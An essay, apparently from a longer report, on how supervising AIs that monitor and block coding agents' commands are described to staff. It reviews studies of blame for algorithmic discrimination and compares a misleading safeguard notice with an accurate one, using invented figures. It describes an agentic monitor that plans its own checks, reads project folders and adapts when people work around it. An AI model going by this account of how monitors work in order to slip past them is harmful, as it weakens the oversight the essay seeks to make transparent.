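Calling a supervising AI "infrastructure" can mislead people about how it behaves. The word isn't strictly false, since a whole company may depend on the AI much as it depends on its network. But a developer who is told that the company has "security infrastructure" will probably expect fixed boundaries. If one of them blocks her, she may copy the data she needs into her project folder and carry on. A supervising AI might read the folder, treat the copy as an attempt to get round it, and report her. She might have asked first if she had known that the system pursued a goal and looked for workarounds.

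If this misunderstanding makes people more accepting, the operator benefits from it, most of all when the overseer is highly agentic, because an accurate description would then put people off most. But people who accept a system under a false description have not really accepted that system. One way to check is to tell them what the description left out and ask again. If 70 per cent accept a system described as "infrastructure", and only 45 per cent still do after learning that it plans its own investigations, then a quarter of those asked had accepted it only because they did not know this.

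Agentic language also misleads. Suppose a company advertises an "AI guardian that understands your business", but the product only blocks email attachments with certain file extensions. Staff may open a dangerous attachment with a harmless extension because they assume the product would have recognised the danger. A customer whose contract never arrives may think the product read it and judged it suspicious. Calling this filter "infrastructure" would be better, because people already tend to see an agent in a filter that surprises or thwarts them.

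Calling an agentic overseer "infrastructure" is misleading, but a rule against human-like language would be too simple. "The system is looking for signs of data theft" is accurate for an AI that plans its own searches, but misleading for a list of forbidden file endings. A trained classifier is harder to describe, because "rule" suggests something written down and "judge" suggests someone weighing the case. An operator could avoid both words and say that the classifier scores each command for danger and blocks those above a threshold.

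### Does the wording protect the people responsible?

How a safeguard is described can also affect whom people blame when it does harm. The most relevant experiments concern hiring. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies. In one, people read that a technology company hired almost no women because whoever screened the applications had rated women lower. Outrage at the discrimination averaged 61 out of 100 when the screener was an algorithm and 73 when it was a human resources specialist (d = 0.42). People thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, and this statistically accounted for the whole difference.

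It is less clear whether this protects the company. In another study, before people had heard of any discrimination, they were angrier with a company that screened with an algorithm than with one that used a human (24 against 11). Hearing about discrimination raised their anger less when the screener was an algorithm, but they ended up about equally angry with both companies (65 and 60). However, when 225 men judged a lawsuit, they found the company less liable if an algorithm had discriminated than if a human had (49 against 67, d = 0.61). The lawsuit alleged intentional discrimination, so the men should have been looking for evidence of prejudice. They might have been less lenient if the charge had been carelessness.

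These studies compare an algorithm with a person, but Bigman and colleagues also tested two descriptions of the same algorithm. They told some participants that the screening algorithm was a tool that computes information, and others that it was like a human who forms tastes and opinions. Participants saw the tool as less prejudiced (46 against 60), but outrage was the same (52 in both groups). As with HealthComp's expressive voice, two effects seem to have cancelled out. People thought the human-like algorithm had worse motives, but something else about it made them more forgiving.

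A conference poster, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), reports a contrary result on motives. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, and it isn't clear what explains the difference.

Agentic descriptions may protect a company from blame better than mechanical ones. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports correlational and experimental evidence that people who see more mind in an AI blame it more for moral violations and hold the company less accountable. If so, an operator might benefit from describing the same system inconsistently, calling it infrastructure when asking people to accept it and saying "the AI made a decision" after something goes wrong.

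*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that participants still held a developer causally responsible for harm when the AI played the leading part. Including the developer in the scenario hardly changed how participants judged the AI, but it lowered their ratings of the human user. A description that omits the developer may therefore lead people to blame the user more, however much agency it gives the AI.

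### Two descriptions of one safeguard

Suppose a company uses a supervising AI to watch its coding agents. The details and figures are invented. A misleading notice might read:

> Your workspace has a built-in security layer that keeps company data safe in the background and makes far fewer mistakes than human reviewers. You don't need to do anything.

Every sentence could be defensible. But the notice hides the AI behind a "layer", borrows the comparison with human failings, and mentions nobody who could answer for a mistake. An accurate notice would be longer:

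> A supervising AI monitors the commands that coding agents run on company machines and cancels those it predicts will delete shared data or send files outside the company. Its goal is to prevent data loss. It decides for itself what to check, may read your project folder, and adapts when people find ways around it. The platform safety team, led by Priya Nair, set this goal and is responsible for the results. Last quarter the AI cancelled 1,200 commands. Engineers checked 200 of these at random and found that 30 were harmless. In a test with 100 dangerous commands, the AI missed 8. If it cancels a command you need, you can call the on-call safety engineer, who can allow it.

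For a sandbox, the second paragraph would describe a system that applies a fixed list of permitted servers, has no goal and doesn't adapt. A sandbox that works properly never misapplies its list, so the error figures would instead cover harmless connections that the list forbids and dangerous ones that it allows.

Even accurate figures can mislead. In the example, 15 per cent of the checked cancellations were mistakes, which implies about 180 mistakes among all 1,200. If the agents ran 400,000 harmless commands that quarter, the company could truthfully announce that the AI had allowed more than 99.9 per cent of them. That figure is useful to someone judging whether the AI will disrupt a project, but a developer whose command was just cancelled needs to know that about one cancellation in seven is wrong so she can decide whether to appeal. The notice should let readers work out the share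 of cancellations that are wrong. It should also report the dangerous commands the AI missed, or people will rely on the AI too much.

Of all the parts of the accurate notice, the statement of what the safeguard blocks has the best experimental support, though the evidence is indirect and comes from research on definite restrictions and visible speed cameras. The notice has to be specific, because pointing to general guidelines backfired in content moderation.

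Naming who set a rule can raise or lower public outrage, depending on that party's reputation. In another of the hiring studies, Bigman and colleagues told some participants about the company that had written the discriminating algorithm. Outrage averaged 5.83 out of 7 when the company was known for treating women badly, 4.96 when it was known for treating them well, and 5.52 when participants heard nothing about it. Outrage at a human discriminator averaged 5.85. If naming were voluntary, operators with bad reputations would be the most likely to stay unnamed, and they are the ones the public most needs to know about. This is an ethical reason to always name the operator, even where doing so makes people less accepting.

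The case for disclosing a system's goals and adaptation is also mainly ethical. Experiments show that people understand such statements, but also that they feel slightly more threatened when they learn that an AI is autonomous, so an operator who cared only about acceptance would not disclose these features.

Publishing error rates could hurt the operator more, since a figure in a notice might damage confidence much as watching an algorithm fail does. Langer and colleagues' suggestion only partly counters this, because performance figures might make the system's name matter less without making the system more popular. The figures are still worth publishing because people need to know how often a safeguard is wrong to decide sensibly how far to rely on it or when to challenge it.

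Evidence that appeals increase acceptance is suggestive at best. The ethical case for offering appeals is stronger because, as stated in the notice, the AI cancels some harmless commands, and people who lose work as a result need someone who can fix the mistake.
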